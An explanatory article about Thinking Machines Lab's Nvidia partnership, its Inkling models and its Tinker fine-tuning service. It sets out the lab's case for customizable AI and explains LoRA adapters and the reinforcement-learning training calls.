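# Thinking Machines Lab's customizable AI and the systems it builds for Nvidia hardware

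## The lab, the Nvidia agreement and the terms needed to follow both

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer of OpenAI until September 2024, launched it publicly on 18 February 2025 and is its chief executive. The lab sells a service that lets customers retrain existing AI models for their own purposes, and since July 2026 it has also released models of its own. On 10 March 2026 the lab and Nvidia, the largest maker of the processors that run AI models, announced a multiyear partnership. It covers a very large quantity of Nvidia's next-generation computers, an Nvidia investment in the lab, and joint work on systems for training and running models.

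The lab had well-known staff but no product when it launched. In *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, Goldman (2025) counted 29 employees on launch day, including at least seven from OpenAI and others from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and Mistral. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman became chief scientist. Barret Zoph, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief technology officer and held the post until January 2026. Murati gave no timeline for a first product or details of funding, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025).

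In its founding statement, Thinking Machines Lab said it aimed to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It wanted wider understanding because, in its view, the science of advanced AI lags behind the technology's abilities, and knowledge of how to train such systems is concentrated in a few top laboratories. It wanted the systems to be customizable because people find them hard to adapt to their "specific needs and values". The lab emphasized general capability because it expected the most advanced models to bring the largest benefits, including new scientific discoveries. It said it was building models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Thirteen months before the Nvidia agreement, then, the lab had already stated its ambition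 to train one.

In the statement, the lab also favored building systems that work alongside people over focusing solely on fully autonomous ones. It wanted these systems to be multimodal, meaning able to handle images and sound as well as text. It planned to publish papers, blog posts and code often. Axios cautioned at the time that this openness would not necessarily extend to the models themselves.

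### Training, adapting and running a model

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input and output are made up of tokens, which are small units of text, image or audio. A short English word is often a single token. Given the tokens so far, the procedure calculates a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights automatically.

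Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer runs the model over a vast amount of general data, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The lab's first model of its own, Inkling, was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Simon Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, by a common rule of thumb. Inkling uses 41 billion weights at a time, so its pre-training took about 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, operations. Work on that scale needs thousands of processors running together for weeks, which is the main reason a lab that plans to pre-train its own models seeks gigawatts of power.

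After pre-training, a model can continue a text plausibly but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training is the later training that shapes its skills and conduct and makes it usable. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026 and trained this way on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of these tasks, part of the score came from a second AI system, which judged both the model's approach and whether its code passed the tests.

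Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a user's own data or toward a user's own goals. It uses the same arithmetic as post-training but differs in who picks the data and whom the result is for. An insurer might fine-tune a model on its past claims decisions to produce a version that writes assessments in the company's style. Tinker, the lab's first product, is a paid service for fine-tuning models on the lab's machines.

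Serving, also called inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but the load on the hardware differs from that of training. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the model has to generate each answer one token at a time while someone waits. A system that trains models well can therefore serve them badly, which is why the March announcement mentions both training and serving.

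A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and retrain. The training data and the code that produced the model can stay private, so "open weights" means less openness than "open source" does for ordinary software. Open weights appeal to businesses because they offer more control. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), an organization can fine-tune such a model on its proprietary data and run it on infrastructure it chooses, with more say over hosting and cost than most closed models allow.

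Customers can sometimes fine-tune a model that does not have open weights. When the lab introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, customers could fine-tune it through Tinker at once, but they could not yet download the versions they had trained because the weights were still closed. The lab intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Until it did, customers could run their customized models only on the lab's service.

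All the Inkling models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each model contains many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small routing network scores the experts and passes the token to only a few of them, whereas a conventional, "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab's first model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion, or about 4 percent, are active for any one token. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka placed it in the same general size class as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models.

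Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory the model needs. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so all 975 billion weights have to stay in memory. At the common precision of two bytes each, they take up nearly two terabytes, and even at half a byte each they take up close to 500 gigabytes. Both are more than fits on a single GPU, the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The model therefore has to be spread over several GPUs, and how fast data moves between them starts to matter about as much as how fast each one computes.

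### What the two companies announced

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia each published the same short text on 10 March. In two of its paragraphs, Murati and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compliment each other. Most of what the public knows about the deal's terms comes from a few clauses in the text.

The partnership is "to deploy at least one gigawatt of next-generation NVIDIA Vera Rubin systems". Vera Rubin follows Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was selling at the time. The systems combine Vera central processors with Rubin GPUs, and the standard unit is a rack of 72 GPUs called the NVL72. A gigawatt is a unit of electric power, so the figure doesn't directly measure computing capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compared that much power to the needs of 750,000 homes.

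A Japanese project provides a better basis for estimating how many GPUs a gigawatt can power. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) describes a 140-megawatt site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks. At the same ratio, a gigawatt would power roughly 196,000 GPUs in about 2,700 racks. This estimate is based on one site, and the actual number would depend on how much of the power goes to cooling and networking, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

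The companies said the machines would be used for the lab's "frontier model training" and for "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale", but did not say how the capacity would be divided. *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*, LexisNexis' copy of the Reuters wire story, reports that the computing power would go "primarily" to training. This may well be right, but there is no equivalent wording in the joint text. The split matters a good deal to the lab's customers, because training builds the lab's own models while the platforms run the customers' models.

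The joint text also says "deploy" but does not specify whether the lab will buy the machines, lease them or rent them in someone else's data center. The wire story said the lab would "procure" the processors, and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would supply them.

Deployment "is targeted for early next year" (early 2027). The companies gave no end date and did not say whether the target covers the full gigawatt or only the first racks. At the time of the announcement, Nvidia had yet to ship the product in volume. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* later reported that shipments were beginning.

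The only sentence about money is that Nvidia "has also made a significant investment" in the lab to support its long-term growth. Nvidia had already invested in 2025, as Bloomberg pointed out, so the agreement deepened an existing tie between a supplier and its customer. The lab's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), said it had advised on both the partnership and the investment, which it called "transactions".

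The engineering clause bears most on the lab's aim, and it is also the vaguest. The partnership includes "an effort to design training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures", but the companies gave no deliverable or date and did not define "systems". In this field the word usually means the software that splits a model across many GPUs, moves data between them and schedules the work, though it can also include the arrangement of the hardware. The plural "architectures" suggests that the work is not confined to Vera Rubin.

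The partnership is also meant to "broaden access to frontier AI and open models" for businesses, research institutions and scientists in general. The companies again did not say how they would do this. They did not promise that the lab's own models would have open weights, and as of March 2026 the lab had not released a model of its own.

The press release closes with a statement of purpose that differs slightly from the lab's founding aim. The 2025 terms were "widely understood", "customizable" and "generally capable"; the new ones are "understandable, customizable, and collaborative". The change from "widely understood" to "understandable" moves the focus from what people know to a property of the system. "Collaborative" replaces "generally capable", although the press release mentions frontier training in its first sentence. The wording of a press release is weak evidence of a change in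 aim, but a reader who wants to hold the lab to its aim should know that there are two versions.

The companies did not disclose the price of the computers, where they will be installed, or which company's engineers will do which part of the design work. Both also declined to give the size of Nvidia's stake when Axios asked about it for *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*.

Axios summarized the engineering clause as "optimizing" the lab's products for Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web (2026) likewise wrote of "optimisation", adding that such close integration at the chip level had helped OpenAI move quickly in earlier years. The companies themselves wrote of designing systems *for* Nvidia architectures, and Wilson Sonsini kept that phrase two days later. The reporters' word is too narrow rather than wrong, since any such effort would no doubt include optimization. Optimizing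 means making an existing product run faster on a given chip, and the developer can usually keep the original. Design starts earlier. It can settle the number format in which a model stores its weights, or how its experts are spread across a rack, and such choices are harder to undo when a customer wants to run the model on another maker's hardware.

### What the lab had released, and when

The lab was no longer in stealth when it made the Nvidia agreement, because it already had a product on the market. *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (Crouse, 2025) reported the service's private beta in October 2025, and the lab announced its general availability before the Nvidia deal. Some coverage still treated the agreement as the lab's first appearance in public. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup* described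 the lab as trading its "stealth" status for "a seat at the big table". It is fair to call the lab secretive, though. Axios observed in March that it had said little about its broader plans, including when its expected frontier models might arrive, and *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) counted Murati's June interview as her first appearance in 18 months.

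The models came after the Nvidia agreement, and every release below predates the early-2027 target for the promised Vera Rubin computers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the lab trained Inkling-Small on GB300 NVL72 racks, which belong to the Blackwell generation.

- **1 October 2025:** The lab announces Tinker, its fine-tuning service, in private beta.
- **10 March 2026:** The lab and Nvidia announce their partnership.
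- **May 2026:** The lab previews its interaction models, built for live conversation, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports are open to selected partners only.
- **15 July 2026:** The lab releases Inkling with open weights (975 billion in total, 41 billion active).
- **30 July 2026:** Inkling-Small follows, also with open weights (276 billion in total, 12 billion active).
- **5 November 2026:** Inkling 2 Small opens the second generation (594 billion in total, 17 billion active), at first through Tinker only.
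- **20 November 2026:** The lab releases an open-weight model that runs on a laptop, with 26.4 billion weights, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

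## What customizable AI means and the case for it

The lab kept only the word "customizable" unchanged when it restated its aim in the Nvidia announcement. The word can describe at least five arrangements, from typing a few instructions to owning a retrained model. They differ in what happens to the model, who can end the arrangement and what it costs.

A home insurer might want a model to make the first decision on water-damage claims. Its policies cover sudden leaks but not slow seepage, and a 400-page manual sets out the rules. Its experienced adjusters also use the photographs and the way customers tell the story to sense which claims are really seepage, but none of them can fully explain how they know.

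### Five degrees of customization

With prompting, the insurer writes its main rules into a text that its software puts in front of every claim it sends to the model. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the software has to send the rules again with each claim. The insurer keeps the text, but the provider can retire the model or the tools around it. In *Deprecations*, for example, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and told customers to move the text into their own code. Prompting costs almost nothing to start, but the bill grows with use. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.5 in August 2026 at $5 per million input tokens, or 50 cents per million for cached tokens, which the provider has recently processed and can reuse. A 2,000-token rule sheet therefore adds one cent to each claim, or a tenth of a cent when cached.

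Supplying documents at run time also leaves the weights unchanged. The software can send the whole manual with each claim if the model accepts an input that long. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling accepts up to a million tokens, several times the length of the manual. The software can instead search the manual and the archive of past decisions and send only the matching passages, which is called retrieval. At GPT-5.5's price, a 200,000-token manual costs a dollar per claim, or ten cents if cached, while 5,000 tokens of retrieved passages cost 2.5 cents. A rule change takes effect as soon as someone edits the document. The insurer owns the documents but still depends on a provider for the model.

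A closed provider can also fine-tune a model for the insurer. The insurer uploads several thousand past claims with the adjusters' decisions, and the provider trains a private version and hosts it. Training changes the model's weights, so the private version can reflect habits of judgment that appear in the decisions but not in the manual. The insurer pays for the training and for each use, but it never receives the weights.

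The provider can also stop offering the service. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was changing the availability of self-serve fine-tuning, in an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A year earlier, as Tessl recalled, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit and a standard model to a store-bought one.

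On Tinker, the insurer's engineers write the training program and run it on their computer. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the four functions through which the program directs the lab's GPUs: one generates answers, one calculates how the weights should change, one applies the change and one saves the result. The changes go into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Because the insurer writes the scoring rule, it could penalize paying a seepage claim twice as heavily as sending a sound claim for inspection. A service that only accepts uploaded examples would not normally allow that. At Tinker's launch, VentureBeat quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that users keep about 90 percent of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90 percent of the infrastructure trouble.

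The lab can withdraw a base model or close the service, but the insurer keeps the training program and the data, and the lab promises never to train on customers' content. Computing is a modest part of the cost. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* lists Tinker's price for the model as $1.50 per million training tokens at the shorter of two context lengths, so one pass over 20,000 past claims of 3,000 tokens each would cost $90. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate answers, and the adjusters' time for checking the examples will probably cost more than either. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, describes one of the lab's own demonstrations, in which Inkling 2 Small prepared data, compared training methods and fine-tuned a small Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. The Qwen model's prediction error on unseen data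 fell by about 15 percent.

If the insurer holds the weights, no supplier can switch its model off. Inkling's Apache 2.0 license permits this, as Brodsky noted in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*. The insurer can then retrain every weight and keep the result on its own machines. A customer that only rents access to an open model can still lose it. One hosting company retired its Inkling service on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the model came out, and recommended a different model, according to Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4*. A customer with its own copy of the weights could have moved it to another host.

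That independence requires hardware and the staff to run it, and how much it requires varies greatly with the size of the model. The full Inkling needs several data-center GPUs just to hold its weights. By contrast, Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* has instructions for training the lab's laptop-sized model on a single GPU with 22 gigabytes of memory, or in a free online notebook.

### The argument from knowledge

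Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* presents an argument from knowledge for going beyond prompts and documents. It makes a separate argument about who should set a model's values.

The lab begins by claiming that the knowledge that makes an organization good at what it does is tacit, local and always changing. On tacit knowledge, it cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can put into words. On local knowledge, it cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek thought that even intelligent planners fail because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who acquired it in their own work and cannot hand it over. The lab's examples are a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display, and the insurer's adjusters would fit just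 as well.

The lab acknowledges that an AI can get ahead without human help in chess and mathematics, because the goal is fixed and easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden. It argues that most work is different.

Its other premise is that a model trained in a handful of places "and then frozen" cannot hold such knowledge. The lab concludes that AI has to be as distributed as the knowledge is, so each organization should train models on what its people know and keep retraining them as that knowledge changes. The lab has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported that the lab's revenue comes from Tinker and that it was not aiming to make money from Inkling.

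The premise about tacit knowledge is the easiest to test, because one of Tinker's customers has come close to doing so. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates wanted to automate how it sorts what its investors read. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, Bridgewater's researchers describe six tasks. Three are yes-or-no judgments: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps answer a given question. The other three involve separating boilerplate from fresh analysis in documents and emails. A model scores a point when its answer matches that of Bridgewater's investors.

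Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 percent when given a plain statement of each task. The investors then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the tasks, which lifted the scores to the mid-70s. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise the scores further. The best prompted model reached 78.2 percent, just short of the 80 percent the investors wanted before they would rely on a system.

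The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on Tinker, which raised its score from 44.8 percent to 84.7 percent. The trained model made 29.8 percent fewer errors than the best prompted model and cost less than a thirteenth as much per task. An early version trained on labels from non-experts did poorly because many of the labels were wrong. The team therefore trained a model on the flawed labels, tested it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model and the label disagreed.

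The result supports the lab's case, but less than the headline numbers suggest. Better instructions raised the general models' score from about 50 percent to 78, and training added another six or seven points. The comparison is rough because the 50 percent is an average over several models, while the 78 is the best model's score. Most of what the investors knew could be written down with enough effort, but the remainder was still valuable because it carried the system over their threshold.

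Bridgewater's figures also show how much depends on having control of the training loop. Standard reinforcement learning brought Qwen only to 73.5 percent, below the best prompted model. The team then made three changes. It rotated through the tasks one batch at a time, it replaced the formula that turns scores into weight updates, and it penalized the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, the "teacher". The quantity it maximized in this last step was

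*r* = reward − β × average(log *p*<sub>student</sub> − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>),

where *p* is the probability that each version assigns to the tokens of the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every 20 steps the current model became the new teacher, provided that it had set a new record on validation data. Without any one of the three changes, accuracy fell to between 72 and 75 percent. An insurer that uploaded its claims to a standard service could easily have ended up with something worse than a good prompt.

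These are Bridgewater's own tests and use its labels. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests because the right answers were* pointed out that the comparison was not independent and that both firms had an interest in the outcome.

The premise that a central model *cannot* hold local knowledge is harder to defend. If several thousand labeled examples can put the investors' judgment into Qwen's weights, they could put it into GPT's too. The obstacle is that Bridgewater keeps the examples to itself. As The Decoder observed, a company that gives such data to a frontier lab risks competing with a product built on it. Thinking Machines makes a similar point in its essay, arguing that a developer with one model for everybody profits by absorbing what makes each customer distinct. This argument about incentives is better than the one from Hayek, because a firm whose advantage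 lies in its data has a reason to train its own model regardless of what a central model could learn.

Hayek's argument also applies inside a firm. An insurer that trains one model on the decisions of 500 adjusters is still pooling scattered knowledge at a center, though a smaller one. A tuned model also stays fixed until someone retrains it. If the insurer changes its rule on seepage on Monday, editing a document puts the new rule into effect that day, but the tuned model keeps applying the old one. A firm therefore has reason to train a model on tacit knowledge but to supply fast-changing knowledge in documents.

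Tinker trains models on the lab's GPUs rather than where the work is done. The customer controls the data and the objective.

Some of the best-known results from Tinker come from fields where the argument from local knowledge hardly applies. VentureBeat reported that the Rotskoff Lab at Stanford used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-weight Llama model to convert systematic chemical names into formulas, raising its accuracy from 15 to 50 percent. The naming rules are public, and the lab compared the model with the same model before training, not with a prompted frontier model. A Princeton team trained a theorem prover that solved 88.1 percent of the problems on a mathematics benchmark within 32 attempts, using a fifth of the data behind a comparable fully trained model. Thinking Machines itself treats mathematics as an exception to its argument. Both results show that training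 works, but they don't show that local knowledge requires it.

### Documents, stronger models and aging

One objection is that long inputs and retrieval can supply local knowledge without any training. The lab replies that know-how is not static and cannot simply be written into a database, and Bridgewater's researchers add that a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words. But the insurer can supply past decisions as well as rules, and models can pick up patterns from examples in their input. Bridgewater reported no test of retrieval or long inputs, so its experiment does not show whether this approach would work. However, the insurer's 20,000 past claims total 60 million tokens, sixty times what Inkling accepts, so the software would have to select a few hundred at most for each decision.

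Training a model and giving it relevant information may work best together. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Training raised the model's score on a forecasting benchmark from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. Always answering 50 percent would score 0 on this benchmark, and perfect foresight would score 100. The gains from training were larger when the model had relevant information that Mantic's research agents had gathered for each question.

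A stronger general model may also overtake a weaker tuned one. Bridgewater's researchers countered that GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate on their tasks. But that comparison covers only one upgrade in one family of models, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. Lower cost is a stronger argument for tuning. When the coding company Cognition trained the open-weight Kimi K3 further, the tuned model scored 50.0 percent on one of the company's coding tests, against 50.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64 percent cheaper, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

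Tuned models are weaker on unfamiliar cases. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to find bugs in code. On cases like those in its training, the model closed a 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed bugs and false alarms. On unfamiliar cases, it only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. The insurer should expect a similar weakness when a new type of pipe starts to fail, a problem the lab's essay doesn't resolve.

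Customized models also age. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to maintain as the original changes. Cognition's use of the lab's own Inkling-Small is an example. In *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), Cognition reports training the model on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text, then applying reinforcement learning. Scores rose from 0.9 to 20.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and from 17.4 to 60.1 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Anthropic's small closed model, Claude Haiku 5.5, still led on seven of the eight tests in Cognition's comparison.

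Cognition announced that model on 4 November 2026. A day later Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small, which it reported scored 72.1 percent on DeepSWE with no help from Cognition. But the newer base trailed Cognition's model by 86.3 to 89.9 on another coding test. It also scored lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 13.1 percent, a figure that a Korean developer forum took from the model card in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026). Inkling 2 Small is also about twice the size of Inkling-Small, so age is not the only difference between them.

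The scores below, in percent, give a longer comparison using Kimi models. They are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 are tuned versions of Kimi K3, and Kimi K3.1 is the newer base model without Cognition's training.

| Test | SWE-2 (September) | Kimi K3.1 | SWE-2.1 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 19.9 | 41.3 |
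| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 54.9 |

Within eleven weeks of its release, SWE-2 was behind the newer base on four of the five tests. Cognition regained the lead on four of them by doing more training on the old base. Tuning can evidently keep pace with newer base models, but Cognition, unlike an insurer, employs specialists who do little else.

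When a customized model ages, the lab says, customers can repeat the job on a better base because they keep their data and training program. The lab has added more than 20 models to Tinker since the launch, several on the day they came out. Newer bases may also learn faster. On an investment-analysis task, 智东西 reported, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to match what Inkling-Small had reached after 200. That makes the computing cheaper, but adjusters must still relabel old claims when the rules change, and the insurer must still check each new version before using it to decide real claims. The lab's essay contains no estimate of what that upkeep costs.

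## How Tinker trains a customer's version of a model

Customers can estimate the computing cost of that upkeep because Tinker charges by the token and publishes its rates. The bill depends on the customer's choice of base model and training method. Most of the price is explained by how Tinker divides the work between the customer's computer and the lab's.

### One training step

The customer's training program is a Python script that can run on a computer without a GPU. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation page *Tinker*, the lab spreads the model over its own GPUs, runs the calculations specified in the script, and recovers from hardware failures without involving the customer. The customer can switch to another base model by editing one string in the script.

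Suppose the home insurer trains on its 20,000 past claims, each with a claim file of about 2,700 tokens and an adjuster's decision of about 300. The script picks a batch of 64 claims and turns each into a list of tokens. For each claim, it also adds a list of multipliers, zero for every token in the claim file and one for every token in the decision, so that the model learns to write decisions rather than claim files.

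The script sends the batch to the lab with the call `forward_backward`. In the forward half, the cluster runs each claim through the model and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token the adjuster actually wrote. It combines these into one measure of error, the loss:

loss = −Σ *m<sub>t</sub>* log *p<sub>t</sub>*,

where *m<sub>t</sub>* is the multiplier for token *t*. If the adjuster wrote "deny" and the model had given that token a probability of 90 percent, it adds 0.1 to the loss. At 10 percent, it adds 2.3. The backward half works through the same calculation in reverse and finds how much the loss would change if each trainable weight rose slightly. These figures are called the gradient. At this point the model itself is still unchanged.

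The second call, `optim_step`, moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the move depends on the learning rate, a number the customer sets, and on running averages of earlier gradients. One pass over the 20,000 claims takes 313 steps. Every so often the script calls `sample`, to test the model on claims it has not trained on, and `save_state`, which stores the trained weights and the running averages so the job can resume from the same point.

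### Reinforcement learning with the same calls

For reinforcement learning, the script uses the same four calls but starts with `sample`, to get several decisions on the same claim. The insurer's code then scores them. Suppose the claim is really seepage, and sending it for inspection scores 1 while paying it scores −2. If two of four decisions are right, the average score is −0.5. The script subtracts this average from each score, giving the right decisions an "advantage" of 1.5 and the wrong ones −1.5.

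The script sends the four answers back through `forward_backward`, this time with the advantages in place of the multipliers. The quantity to maximize is

Σ (*p*<sub>learner</sub> / *p*<sub>sampler</sub>) × advantage,

added up over the tokens of each answer. The fraction corrects for any difference between the model that wrote the answer and the model now in training, which may have moved on by a step or two. After `optim_step`, the tokens of the right answers are more likely and those of the wrong answers less so. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim.

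In code, the two methods differ only in the name of a loss function and the numbers that go with each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists one built-in loss for supervised training and several for reinforcement learning, most of which differ in how they stop a single batch from moving the model too far. Customers can also write their own loss function, which stays on their computer. Thinking Machines Lab explains that Tinker first runs the model forward and then requests a second pass with a weighted version of the standard loss. By the chain rule, once the customer's computer has calculated how the loss depends on each token's probability, the cluster needs only those sensitivities, one number per token, to find the gradient. Using a custom loss requires an extra forward pass.

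Competitors now offer much the same interface. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a training service with calls named `forward_backward` and `forward_backward_custom`, and Baseten's service also uses `forward_backward` and several of the same loss names. A customer who leaves Tinker would have to adapt the script but probably not rethink it.

### The adapter

Tinker leaves the base model's own weights as they were and trains only the LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with

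*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices, *r* is their narrow dimension, called the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *W* may have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67.1 million weights. At rank 32, Tinker's default, *A* has 32 rows and 8,192 columns and *B* has 8,192 rows and 32 columns. Together they hold 524,288 weights, or 0.78 percent as many.

This saving limits what training can change. *A* reduces 8,192 incoming numbers to 32, and *B* expands those 32 back to 8,192, so whatever training adds to the matrix can act only through those 32 numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

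An adapter also reduces the arithmetic in training. For an *N* by *N* matrix, full fine-tuning needs about 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to run the model forward, *N*² to pass the error back to the previous layer, and *N*² to find the gradient of *W* itself. LoRA skips the gradient of *W* and adds 6*Nr* multiplications for the two thin matrices. With *N* at 8,192 and *r* at 32, LoRA needs 67.4 percent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

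The memory saving is much larger. Full fine-tuning requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every weight, often at four bytes each. For Inkling's 975 billion weights, these would add nearly 12 terabytes to the two terabytes of the model itself. Training an adapter requires these extra values only for the adapter's own weights, so the lab needs little more hardware to train it than to run the model.

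### Sharing one base model

Because the base model never changes, many customers can train on the same copy at once. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*, Tinker assigns each job to a pool of machines with the base model already loaded. The machines run in lockstep through what the lab calls clock cycles. In each cycle, they process whatever batches have arrived, each with its own customer's adapter, and then update the adapters.

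A small job running alone would waste most of such a pool. A batch of 64 claims may be too little work to keep the GPUs busy, and in reinforcement learning they would sit idle whenever the insurer's code stopped to score answers. Other customers' batches fill these gaps, so the lab can charge each customer for tokens rather than for hours of reserved hardware. When Tinker launched, Thinking Machines Lab said it chose LoRA because the method lets several training runs share one pool of computing, which lowers costs. LoRA also lets one server answer requests for many adapters at once.

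The drawback of this sharing is waiting time. A small batch takes as long as a large one, since both have to wait for the cycle to end. Thinking Machines Lab's *Async and Futures* put a cycle at about ten seconds in late 2025. A script that sends `forward_backward`, waits for the result and only then sends `optim_step` uses three cycles per step, while one that sends both together uses one. For the insurer's 313 steps, the first script would take more than two and a half hours and the second about 52 minutes. The lab also warns customers not to cancel and resend slow requests, because resending adds to the load on a busy system and can keep a job from making any progress.

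If Tinker is cheap because of sharing, its advantage should be greatest for models that a customer could not load alone. Huynh (2026), writing for the cloud company Beam in *Tinker Model Pricing*, found roughly this pattern. He judged Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and for work that comes in bursts, but two to four times as expensive as plain GPU time for small models that customers could train themselves. Beam sells its own computing, so the multiple deserves some caution, but the pattern makes sense.

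### When an adapter is enough

*LoRA Without Regret*, which chief scientist John Schulman wrote with the lab in September 2025, presents evidence that adapters usually don't learn much less than full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512, and again with full fine-tuning. A badly chosen learning rate can make either method look worse than it is, so the team tried a range of rates for every setup and compared the best results. The main supervised tests used one public dataset for following instructions and another for reasoning.

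On small and medium datasets, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest, as if they had run out of capacity. They kept learning after that, but less efficiently.

The result holds only if the adapter covers the layers that process each token separately, which contain most of the model's weights and include the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Earlier practice often put adapters only on the attention matrices, through which a model relates tokens to one another. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than one with 240 million weights in the layers that process tokens separately. On a 10,000-example set, adapters also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help.

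Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule customers can use to judge whether an adapter is large enough for their job. For supervised training, the adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens for the model to learn to write. The insurer's 20,000 decisions come to 6 million such tokens. Going by the adapter sizes the lab published for an eight-billion-weight Llama model, a rank-32 adapter would have about 88 million weights, which is ample. Cognition's training of Inkling-Small on a few trillion tokens is a different kind of job, and no adapter of ordinary size would come close to meeting the rule.

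Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity than supervised training. In the lab's tests on mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1 matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The team had expected this because every token of a supervised training example carries some information, while in this kind of reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single grade.

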